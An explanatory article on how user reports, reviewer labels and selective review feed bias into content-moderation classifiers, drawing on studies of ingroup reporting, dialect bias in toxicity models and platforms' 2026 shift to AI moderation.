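# Feedback loops and inherited bias in content-moderation classifiers trained on user reports

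## How user reports become training data for a moderation classifier

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules and what to do about them. Large platforms receive far more posts than people can read, so they rely on classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. A classifier learns from examples, many of which come from ordinary moderation. Users report a post, a moderator judges whether it breaks a rule, and engineers train the classifier on that judgment.

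Users who report posts and moderators who review them may treat some groups of users more harshly than others, and a classifier trained on their decisions can do the same. The classifier also helps choose which posts people review next, so its mistakes can skew the data used to train its next version. This cycle, in which a model's outputs change its later training data, is called a feedback loop. Platforms do not always use the term as a criticism. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, last updated in 2022, describes the company's "human-technology feedback loop" as vital to keeping its systems current. Such updates are useful because a classifier would otherwise soon miss new slang.

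King and Gotimer (2020) recall in *How We Review Content* that Facebook at first relied solely on users to report posts, which staff then reviewed one by one. By November 2024, Meta stated that its technology removes most violating content before anyone reports it. Proactive detection means finding posts by classifier score, without waiting for a report. Reports still matter because they can identify posts that the classifier missed.

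### One post, from publication to training row

Someone might greet a friend in a comment with a slur that their own group has reclaimed. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives such words as an example of a hard case, because one person may use them as hate speech and another as self-empowerment.

The classifier screens the comment first. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), submitted to California's attorney general in April, gives the fullest official description of this stage. Automated systems check each upload before it appears, using signals such as keywords, images, descriptions and audio. If they find nothing, the post goes up. If they find a possible violation, they remove the post when confidence is high and otherwise pass it to staff.

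In practice, "high confidence" means a score above a threshold set by the platform, at which it removes a post or sends it to a person. Suppose the platform removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 for review. The comment scores 0.62, so the platform publishes it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person. A platform with this design can treat posts quite differently from one day to the next by moving a threshold, without retraining anything.

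A user who takes offence at a comment can file a report (also called a flag), a complaint that the comment breaks the platform's rules. The user has to fit the complaint into the platform's categories and may never learn the outcome. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people with experience of flagging, most of them from marginalized groups, and found large gaps in their understanding of how platforms evaluate flags. YouTube only thanked users for flagging, while Facebook let them follow the outcome. Users who never hear the outcome have little chance to learn what the platform counts as a violation.

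A user report may not reach a person. If Meta's technology can analyze the reported post, it automatically acts on the post or leaves it alone. Otherwise the post joins a review queue, which also includes posts the technology found. Meta orders the queue by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules. That last estimate presumably comes from a classifier, in which case a low-scoring post can wait a long time even after a user has reported it. TikTok also sends some videos to staff simply because they have many views.

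The comment eventually reaches a reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the rules. Reviewers may be paid moderators, volunteers or hired annotators. This reviewer sees a slur, doesn't know about the friendship, and marks the comment as hate speech. The recorded decision, violating or not violating, is the comment's label.

Users can appeal when a platform restricts their posts, and appeals often succeed. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal channels, and according to the European Commission the platforms reversed 30% of them. Because users choose what to appeal, this figure doesn't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole. The appeals TikTok describes come from people whose posts or accounts it restricted, so they don't correct cases where a reviewer wrongly left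 a post up.

Suppose the commenter does not appeal. The text and its label become a row in the next training set. Meta says, "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology." TikTok says less specifically that human moderation provides feedback to its models. Engineers then retrain the classifier, fitting it again on data gathered while the earlier version was in use. Afterwards, a similar greeting between two other friends might score 0.75 instead of 0.62 and go to review although nobody had reported it.

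### Where bias can enter

Suppose users publish 10,000 posts in a day. The platform automatically removes 20 that score above 0.95. Another 80 that score between 0.70 and 0.95 join the review queue, along with 100 lower-scoring posts that users reported. Reviewers have time for 120 of these 180 posts and find that 70 violate the rules. These 120 decisions are added to the training set. The other 9,880 posts receive no human decision.

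Labels like these, which exist only for posts someone chose to review, are called selective labels. In this example, 58% of them are "violating", but that figure is almost useless for estimating how common violations are among the 10,000.

Users who report posts can introduce bias. If members of one group readily report another group's posts, those posts will fill more of the 100 places for reported posts. Users also sometimes report things the rules allow. Zhang and colleagues cite research on players of online games who flagged teammates they blamed for a defeat, and on fans of Chinese celebrities who organized mass reporting of critical posts.

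Bias can enter the training data through the reviewers, who may misread one group's speech more often than another's, or through the selection of posts for review. That selection depends partly on user reports, but also on the classifier's scores, the order of the queue and the number of staff on shift. If the selection is skewed, fair-minded reviewers will still produce accurate labels for an unrepresentative set of posts, and the classifier will get no correction on the kinds of post that never reach them.

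The balance between these sources has shifted. Meta says its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts users had reported, and that many of the resulting decisions were of little use for improving its technology. It now prioritizes posts that are severe, viral or likely to break its rules. On a separate page from 2022, Meta mentions a system that learns from millions of current posts and helps pick the training data. Both changes have a sensible purpose, but they leave less of the selection to users who report posts and more to Meta's own models.

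A classifier trained on biased labels can reproduce the bias, treating groups as unequally as the reviewers did, or amplify it, treating them more unequally. A common way to measure this is to compare the groups' false positive rates, the share of each group's permitted posts wrongly judged violating. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 permitted posts from each of two groups and get 50 of group A's wrong and 100 of group B's, so their false positive rates are 5% and 10%. A classifier trained on their labels reproduces the bias if its rates are also 5% and 10%, and amplifies it if its rates are 5% and 15%.

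A classifier with error rates of 2% for group A and 6% for group B is harder to judge. It makes fewer mistakes about both groups, and the gap has narrowed from five percentage points to four, but group B's rate is now three times group A's instead of double. Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether testers compare differences or ratios, and they should choose before they see the results. A single round of training can produce amplification without a feedback loop, but a loop can keep widening the gap.

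### What "bias" means when the rules are contested

These calculations assume that someone knows which posts are permitted. The platform usually decides this. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions. A company writes those terms and can change them, and people who call its classifier biased may be making different complaints.

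One complaint is that decisions depart from the written policy, as when reviewers remove reclaimed slurs that the policy allows. Another is that error rates are unequal. Mistakes may be rare overall but still fall mainly on one group. People who make either complaint use the policy to judge which decisions are correct. Someone who objects that the policy imposes one group's norms on another rejects that standard, and may still object when every decision follows the policy.

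Removing the same posts containing a reclaimed slur can be a mistake under one policy and correct under another. Suppose a group publishes 1,000 posts, of which 200 use the word among friends and none attacks anyone. A classifier removes 100 of the 200 and nothing else. If the policy permits friendly use, all 1,000 posts were permitted and the false positive rate is 10%. If the policy bans the word outright, the false positive rate is zero, because the classifier removed none of the 800 permitted posts, but it missed 100 violations. Better labels could help under the first policy, but under the second they would lead to more removals, and only a change of rule would satisfy the people who use the word.

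Moderation policies contain words such as "hateful" that need interpreting, so two careful reviewers from different backgrounds can read the same policy sentence and disagree about whether a post violates it. The post's label doesn't record whose interpretation prevailed.

### The move from reviewers to AI in 2026

During 2026, both Meta and TikTok automated more of this work. In March, Meta's *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) announced that over the next few years the company would deploy "more advanced AI systems" wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools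 were built on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, relayed a Financial Times report from June that AI already handled half of Meta's review tasks, with a target of 90% by the end of the year. Two other summaries of the report, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, limit the 90% target to certain types of content. Both add that the models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, which, according to heise online, included decisions on appeals. Those decisions therefore continue to influence moderation through the models, even as the remaining reviewers make fewer new ones.

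Some of Meta's staff think the company has moved too fast. Insiders told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, which Meta disputes. On 25 November the Guardian published further staff accounts, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes. Employees described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that in its tests the AI systems make fewer mistakes than people on average.

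Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while results in a particular language get worse. The employees are unnamed and gave no error rates. Meta's figures come from its own tests, and its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison cannot expose a bias that those reviewers share.

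TikTok had already automated most of its moderation. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In the EU, its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) puts the automated share at 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, which leaves roughly six million that involved a person. TikTok's moderation staff for the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

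TikTok made more cuts in July but did not attribute them to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In August it announced that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

### What the platforms do not disclose

Meta's and TikTok's descriptions leave out much of what an outsider would need to look for a feedback loop. Neither company explains whether a user report only places a post in the review queue or also goes into the training data. If reports only send posts to review, a reviewer can reject a malicious report, and the classifier gains a correct example of a permitted post. But if reports themselves serve as labels, the reporters' prejudices reach the classifier without a reviewer checking them first.

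The descriptions also omit the thresholds, the retraining schedule, and the shares of training data that come from user reports, classifier selection and random sampling. They leave unclear whether a successful appeal changes a post's label in the training set. It is also unclear whether the set includes unappealed automatic removals as examples of violations, which would mean the classifier learns partly from its own output.

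Published accuracy figures do not show how errors are distributed across groups. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a post about the company's fifth European transparency report, gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, with no breakdown by language or group of users. If 95% of the decisions behind such a figure concerned one group and were 99.5% accurate, and the other 5% concerned a second group and were 93.5% accurate, the overall rate would still be 99.2%, but the second group's error rate would be thirteen times as high as the first's.

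## Collecting user reports: who reports, and which posts go unreported

Users can report only the posts they see, and most people who see a harmful post don't report it. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) cites figures from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, showing that only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they encountered. A classifier trained on reported posts therefore depends on what a minority of users notice and care about.

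### Abuse of one's own side

Enock and colleagues ran five preregistered experiments in 2023, meaning they set down their planned analyses in advance. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the paper in June 2026. The participants were Americans, about half from each side of a political dispute. They read a short news story and then scrolled through mock comments, 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical. One abusive comment called for a party's supporters to be hanged, while a critical one complained that the party focused on the wrong issues. Participants clicked a flag icon under any comment they found offensive and would normally report.

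The researchers changed only the target of otherwise identical comments, so any difference in reporting had to come from who was attacked. In four experiments, each participant saw comments about only one side, while in the fifth, comments about both sides appeared in the same feed.

| Dispute | Participants | Abuse of own side reported | Abuse of other side reported | Increase in odds | Increase in probability |
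|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political parties | 316 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 31% | 15% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% | 49.4% | 27% | 12% |
| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% | 48.6% | 37% | 16% |
| Abortion, one side per feed | 319 | 65.4% | 53.7% | 63% | 22% |
| Abortion, both sides in one feed | 310 | 60.4% | 56.6% | 17% | 7% |

Enock and colleagues state that participants were 17% to 63% more likely to report abuse of their own side than abuse of the other side. Those percentages compare odds, meaning the chance of reporting divided by the chance of not reporting. In the first abortion experiment, the odds were 1.89 (65.4 to 34.6) for abuse of a participant's own side, 63% higher than the 1.16 (53.7 to 46.3) for abuse of the other. Most readers will take "more likely" to mean probability, which was only 7% to 22% higher.

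The bias also varied between groups, with no consistent split between left and right. Republicans reported 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats reported the two at almost the same rate. In the vaccination experiment, opponents of vaccines favoured their own side when reporting abuse, while supporters did so only when reporting criticism. Both sides of the climate dispute showed the bias. When one feed contained abuse of both sides, supporters of abortion rights still reported more of the abuse aimed at their own side, but opponents did not.

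Participants reported no more than 5% of the mild criticism, but their bias was proportionally larger than for abuse. In the climate experiment, they reported 4.6% of criticism of their own side and 0.5% of criticism of the other. This bias could matter a great deal on a real platform, where criticism is presumably far more common than abuse. At those rates, someone who saw 100 abusive and 2,000 critical comments about their own side would report about 57 of the abusive comments and 92 of the critical ones. If the rules permit criticism, 62% of those reports would be mistaken, compared with 17% if the same numbers of abusive and critical comments were about the other side.

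The mock feed was very different from ordinary social media. The researchers paid participants, pointed out the report button and warned that some comments might be hateful, which probably explains why people reported about half the abuse. The comments had no usernames, profile pictures or likes. The samples were American but not nationally representative, and the researchers didn't measure how strongly participants identified with their side. The experiments are good evidence that people report identical abuse unequally, but a platform can't use them to estimate how large the gap is among its own users.

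### How the audience turns bias into skewed data

Opposite biases can cancel out. Suppose readers on both sides report 40% of the abuse of the other side that they see. The largest odds ratio in the experiments, 1.63, would raise this to 52.1% for abuse of their own side. If 80% of readers belong to side X and 20% to side Y, the share of views that lead to a report is:

- abuse of X: 0.8 × 52.1% + 0.2 × 40% = 49.7%
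- abuse of Y: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 52.1% = 42.4%

With an evenly split audience, both rates are 46%, even though each reader is as biased as before. Misreading the 63% as a ratio of probabilities would change 52.1% to 65.2% and give rates of 60.2% and 45.0%, about doubling the gap. Who sees a post depends partly on how the platform ranks posts.

A platform that waits for several reports before acting can widen the gap. Real users report much less than paid participants, so this example uses a hundredth of the rates above and assumes each post gets 1,000 views. An abusive post about X then attracts 5.0 reports on average, and one about Y attracts 4.2. If one report triggers a review, about 99% of both kinds reach a reviewer. If the platform waits for five, 55% of the posts abusing X and 42% of those abusing Y are reviewed. At ten reports, the figures fall to 3.1% and 1.2%, so posts abusing X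 are 2.6 times as likely to be reviewed. This calculation assumes readers decide independently whether to report a post, but they often don't.

Some posts reach almost nobody who would object to them. *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) examined links that Italian Facebook users shared in 2017 and 2018. The ten most reported websites were nine major news outlets and a satirical site, and fact-checkers found that the reported news stories were true. To explain this, Coscia and Rossi simulated about 16,000 users who mostly followed sources and befriended people with similar politics. These users reported items that seemed too untruthful or too far from their own views. In the simulation, popular, moderate sources drew most of the reports because they reached people of every opinion, while extreme and inaccurate items circulated among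 people who agreed with them.

The simulation assumes partisan reporting, so it can't show that partisanship caused the pattern in Italy. It also concerns misinformation rather than abuse, but abuse posted in a group whose members all dislike the target could plausibly go unreported too.

In a later simulation, described in *A potential mechanism for low tolerance feedback loops*, Westermann and Coscia (2022) made one side 10% less tolerant of opposing views than the other. Although that side made up only about 22% of users, news sources on the opposite side drew more reports unless tolerance was already very low. When each side could adjust its tolerance to pull news sources towards its own views, both became much less tolerant, so users' behaviour can create a feedback loop without a classifier.

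Unequal reporting doesn't prove that reporters are biased, because one group may break the rules more often. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, a system on X in which users assess whether posts are misleading. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though it counted a post as misleading only if a diverse range of users agreed. The researchers concluded that political bias among the raters could not explain the difference. A platform that forced report rates to be equal could therefore introduce a new error.

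### Disagreement, grudges and campaigns

Facebook once removed a picture of two men kissing, a still from the British soap opera *EastEnders*, after several users reported it as graphic sexual content. It later restored the picture and apologized. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, use the case to show that a report records an objection and perhaps the category the user chose, but seldom how strongly the user felt or why. The systems Crawford and Gillespie examined gave users no way to say that a post was disturbing but should stay up. Someone building a classifier who takes the chosen category at face value would label the kiss as sexual content.

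Users also report posts as a prank, to harm a competitor or to pursue a dispute that began elsewhere, and Crawford and Gillespie note that a platform often can't distinguish these motives. Even sincere reporters may not apply the platform's rules. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed relied mainly on their own sense of right and wrong, then looked for a category that fitted. Few had consulted the platform's guidelines. Several had reported posts at a friend's request, usually after deciding that they agreed, but one said he might do so "without even checking it".

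Organized groups can report posts in bulk. Crawford and Gillespie describe Operation Smackdown, in which bloggers directed supporters to report pro-Muslim videos on YouTube as promoting terrorism. The campaign began in 2007 and was still active in 2011. It used step-by-step instructions, playlists of targets and a Twitter feed announcing the video of the day. In 2012 critics accused a conservative group called Truth4Time of coordinating reports against pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because pro-gay activists were reporting its members' posts.

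Many independent complaints are reasonable evidence that something is wrong with a post, so a common safeguard is to trust a report more when many people make it. Coordinated campaigns undermine this safeguard because a hundred complaints that follow one instruction are little better evidence than a single complaint. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees knew people from marginalized groups who had lost their accounts after hostile users falsely reported them for spam and similar offences. If the platform uses such decisions as training labels, a classifier may learn to treat the victims' posts as spam.

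### Why people who are targeted may not report

Reporting takes effort, and people who face frequent abuse have to do it repeatedly. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that queer and trans people, people of colour and women regularly meet "really heinous comments". The same person had become selective about what to report because platforms ignored so many complaints. Another saw a post accusing a sexual assault victim of lying but did not report it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Some people also fear retaliation. Reports are anonymous, but one interviewee who both reported a post and spoke out against it received abusive private messages from its author.

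PEN America's *Shouting into the Void*, written with the technology non-profit Meedan, argues that reporting systems "further traumatize and disempower those facing abuse". Users differ in how readily they report abuse, as victims of crime differ in how readily they go to the police. If reviewers wrongly reject one group's complaints, its members may stop reporting, and the platform's records will then show less abuse of that group.

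It is hard to say how common this is, because Zhang and colleagues interviewed only people who had reported something within the past month, which excludes anyone who had given up reporting altogether. Some targeted groups may report more than others because they see more abuse.

### When an unreported post is stored as harmless

Training a classifier requires examples of permitted posts as well as violating ones, and unreported posts are plentiful and free. But the lack of a report is weak evidence that a post is permitted. Crawford and Gillespie point out that people who don't report a post may approve of it, not care, think reporting is futile, or find it offensive but believe it should stay up.

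Even when few labels are wrong, most of the violations can be mislabeled. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, users report 45 of these, and reviewers confirm all 45. If the builder labels the remaining 9,955 posts as permitted, only 55 of those labels are wrong, or about 0.55%, but they cover more than half of all the violations. Each wrong label trains the classifier to let similar posts through.

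Unequal reporting makes this worse. If reviewers judge every reported post correctly and the builder stores the rest as permitted, the classifier's score estimates

P(recorded as violating) = P(violating) × P(reported, given violating).

If every violating post had the same chance of being reported, all scores would shrink by the same proportion, and lowering the threshold would compensate. In the example with an 80% side-X audience and one reader per post, the chance of a report was 49.7% for abuse of X and 42.4% for abuse of Y. A comment about X with a 70% chance of being abusive would then score 0.35, and a comment about Y with an 80% chance would score 0.34. The comment more likely to be abusive gets the lower score, and moving a shared threshold can't change that order.

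Unreported posts can also be poor examples of permitted speech because they are too bland. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, used moderation logs from 49 Reddit communities to compare comments that moderators had removed, explicitly approved or never reviewed. Approved comments contained much of the anger, swearing and insults found in removed ones, whereas unreviewed comments were mostly inoffensive.

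Samory then trained simple word-based classifiers on removed and unreviewed comments. They told those two sets apart with a median accuracy of 74%, but only 58% when separating removed comments from approved ones. They correctly identified just 46% of approved comments, which is worse than guessing, so they would have removed over half of what moderators chose to keep. Classifiers trained on removed and approved comments reached 66% on the same task. Newer language models would probably do better, but a test that uses unreviewed posts as its permitted examples could still overstate their accuracy.

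Platforms have records of approved posts, which outside researchers rarely see. A platform can use these posts as examples of permitted content and leave unreported posts unlabelled until a reviewer has looked at a sample. It needs the sample as well as the approved posts, because Samory's classifiers trained on approved comments correctly recognized only 59% of unreviewed ones.

### Labels, a queue or one signal among several

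Using reports as labels costs almost nothing and lets a classifier respond to new kinds of abuse before reviewers have labeled examples of them. But even sincere reporters would supply many false examples of abuse if they treated criticism of their own side as the climate participants did.

Sending reported posts to reviewers is slower and more expensive, but the posts they clear become difficult examples of permitted speech, which Samory's unreviewed comments lacked. For most rules, review seems the better choice. It still misses posts that nobody reported, and a large campaign can use up reviewers' time even if they reject every complaint.

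Reviewers might make better decisions if users could explain their reports. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, randomly assigned each of 2,936 Americans to one of 54 versions of a report form. Participants felt they had more of a say when the form included a text box, and found the process more transparent when the form displayed the platform's guidelines. The experiment measured perceptions, not the accuracy of reports. An explanation could still give a reviewer information missing from the post, such as the meaning of a coded insult.

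A platform can also combine reports with the signals that Meta uses to order its queue, so that a threat with two reports goes ahead of a harmless joke with 500. But if the builder makes the number of reports an input to the classifier, the classifier may learn which posts annoy active reporters. That input also wouldn't help screen posts at upload, before anyone can report them. A platform can avoid both problems by using reports to order the queue but keeping them out of the classifier's inputs.

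### Giving some reporters more weight

Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought that platforms should give less priority to people who had abused the reporting system. A simple version would weight each reporter by (upheld reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2). Someone with 45 of 50 reports upheld would have a weight of 0.88, and someone with 2 of 50 upheld would have 0.06, so it would take about 15 people with the poorer record to equal one with the better record. This would make campaigns by known abusers much less effective, but new accounts would still be a problem because they would start at 0.5.

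The calculation depends on reviewers being right. Suppose members of two groups each file 100 valid reports, and reviewers uphold 90 from the first group but only 60 from the second because they miss the insults involved. The weights become 0.89 and 0.60, so the reviewers' mistakes make the second group's next reports carry less weight. The online game *League of Legends* had a more extreme version of this problem. In its Tribunal, set up in 2011, players judged reported behaviour and earned points for voting with the majority, and those who consistently disagreed could lose their vote.

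Weighting reports by each reporter's accuracy also fails to correct the main bias found in Enock and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy is calculated only from the reports a person files, so someone who correctly reports abuse aimed at their own side but ignores abuse aimed at the other can have a perfect record.

Another option is to weight reports to balance the groups they come from. In the 80/20 audience, giving each report from side Y four times the weight of one from side X would remove the gap. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, small, politically mixed groups of laypeople who saw only a headline and opening sentence matched the performance of fact-checkers who researched the whole article, which offers some support for balancing. But those laypeople were asked to rate articles, while users decide for themselves whether to report a post. To balance their reports,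 a platform would have to infer their politics or ethnicity, which is intrusive and easy to get wrong.

### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can designate a body with expertise in a particular kind of illegal content as a trusted flagger, and platforms must then prioritize its notices in that field (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers*, 2026). On 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states (Jahangir, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*, 2026). They included child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms.

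Trusted flaggers can report on behalf of people who can't or won't do so themselves. France's first trusted flagger, the charity e-Enfance, runs a national helpline for young people facing harassment and other online harms, and its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) covers its first year of reporting. The system also has safeguards that ordinary reporting lacks. Platforms must still check whether the content is illegal, and regulators can suspend or withdraw trusted flagger status, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. Trusted flaggers must also publish reports on the notices they submit, the types of content involved and what the platforms did, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under DSA*.

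Giving some notices priority can skew training data even when every notice is correct. A group with a well-funded organization behind it will get more of its complaints to reviewers than a group without one, so the training data will contain more examples of the violations that concern that group. The law covers only illegal content, so ordinary user reports remain important for enforcing the platforms' own rules.

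Some reports come from state agencies, which raises a further worry. YouTube's earlier scheme for "super flaggers", who could report up to 20 videos at a time, included a counter-terrorism unit of London's Metropolitan Police. On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public social media posts and seek trusted flagger status to counter people-smuggling networks. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organizations want the Commission to withdraw the proposed powers, which they say would weaken the law's protection against government overreach. If the plan goes ahead and platforms train classifiers on the resulting decisions, posts about migration could make up a larger share of the training data even if they were no more likely to break the law than before.

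## Labelling and training: how the classifier learns reviewers' bias

After reviewers label a set of posts, engineers adjust the classifier's internal weights until its scores match the reviewers' decisions as closely as possible. This procedure doesn't use the platform's rules. If 100 posts look alike to the classifier and reviewers marked 30 of them as violating, the usual training method penalizes the classifier least when it scores each post at 0.30. A score therefore predicts what reviewers would decide, and it reflects how likely a post is to break the rules only to the extent that the reviewers were right.

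For any one kind of post, an accurate classifier's score is:

P(violating) × share of violations reviewers catch + P(permitted) × reviewers' false positive rate

Suppose 10% of a certain kind of joke breaks the rules in each of two dialects, and reviewers catch 90% of those violations. They also wrongly label some permitted jokes as violations, 5% in the first dialect and 25% in the second. A classifier trained on these labels will score the jokes at about 0.14 in the first dialect and 0.32 in the second, although the true rate is 0.10 in both. A more powerful model won't fix this, because fitting the labels more closely reproduces the difference more exactly.

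### Dialect and identity words as stand-ins for violations

A classifier can treat groups differently without knowing who wrote a post, because spelling, grammar and vocabulary often indicate the writer's group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give an example from Perspective API, a Google tool that many websites have used to score comments for toxicity. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic. The second sentence is an inoffensive equivalent of the first in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people use.

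The name of a group can have the same effect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes an earlier test in which Perspective API gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The API's training data contained many comments that used "gay" as an insult.

A classifier can learn bias even if every label is right. Suppose 80 posts in a training set contain the word "gay", and 60 of them are abusive because users tend to report abusive posts. The classifier learns that 75% of posts with this word break the rules. Across the whole platform, 2,000 posts might contain the word. If only the same 60 are abusive, the actual rate is 3%. Relabelling the 80 posts would not correct this, so the engineers would need to add ordinary posts that contain the word.

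### Ratings by men and women

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether it matters who supplies the labels. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated by ten paid reviewers on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". About 56% of the reviewers said they were men and 29% said they were women.

Men agreed with each other slightly more than women did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.494 among men and 0.468 among women. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did.

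The researchers then built ten training sets from men's ratings, ten from women's and ten from a mixture of both, and trained a simple word-based classifier on each. They tested the classifiers on new comments, using men's and women's ratings in turn as the correct answers. The table gives the true positive rate, or sensitivity, which is the share of comments rated toxic that the classifier also labelled toxic.

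| Classifier trained on | Tested against men's labels | Tested against women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Women's ratings | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Both kinds of classifier were worse at matching women's judgments, and training on women's ratings barely helped. The gap Binns and colleagues measured was in sensitivity, meaning that the classifiers missed more of the comments women found toxic. Specificity, the share of acceptable comments that a classifier leaves alone, was similar for men's and women's labels. Binns and colleagues write that the classifiers could be considered unfair to women because they produced "more false positives" against women's labels, but the results don't show that the classifiers flagged more comments that women found acceptable.

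How Binns and colleagues built the labels may explain part of the gap. For each comment, they drew ten ratings from reviewers of one sex, allowing repeats. Fewer women than men had rated each comment, so the women's averages often came from fewer people and were probably noisier, which makes them harder for any classifier to predict. The researchers chose gender mainly because the data were convenient, and they disclaim any general conclusion about how men and women judge offence. Classifiers trained on mixed ratings had the highest sensitivity on every test set, which is some reason not to rely on one group's labels alone.

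### African American English in the training data

The evidence on dialect is stronger. Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, and estimated from each tweet's words whether it was in African American English (AAE) or "White-aligned" English. Tweets more likely to be in AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

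Classifiers trained on these tweets had much higher false positive rates for AAE tweets than for White-aligned tweets. The first classifier's false positive rate for the "offensive" label was 46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for White-aligned tweets. The second classifier's rate for the "abusive" label was 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for White-aligned tweets. The first classifier was also more likely to miss White-aligned tweets that reviewers had marked as hateful or offensive: it missed 7.9% of them, compared with 1.1% of such tweets in AAE.

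Yet the first classifier was more accurate overall on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%) because of how the tweets were labelled. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) found that reviewers had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in its test portion of this dataset as toxic. A classifier that marked all of those AAE tweets as toxic would have been 97% accurate on them. Only 49 AAE tweets in that portion were labelled non-toxic, so the 46.3% probably rests on few examples and could easily be quite inaccurate.

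It may also be too low, because these rates were calculated as if the reviewers' labels were correct. If reviewers wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the test counted the classifier's result as correct.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or white Americans. One classifier marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the second's. Another marked 11.1% and 6.1% as hate speech. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the gaps might reflect differences in what the two groups wrote as well as bias.

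To reduce this problem, the researchers compared only tweets containing the same word. The gaps generally narrowed, and a few reversed. Among tweets with a common spelling of the n-word, one classifier marked 57.8% of those from the Black-aligned group as hate speech and 64.5% of those from the white-aligned group. But among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier marked 7.4% from the Black-aligned group and 2.7% from the white-aligned group. Vocabulary therefore explains some of the overall difference, but probably not all of it.

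Some classifiers of this generation are still available. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one of them, toxic-bert, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English (AAE) as for standard American English.

### What reviewers believe

A reviewer's demographic group is a rough guide to how that person will label posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) also measured reviewers' beliefs by asking participants about politics, free speech, tradition and race. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

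Beliefs mattered most for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. In the first study, the higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts (correlation −0.51). Conservatives also found them less offensive (−0.37). Black participants rated them slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

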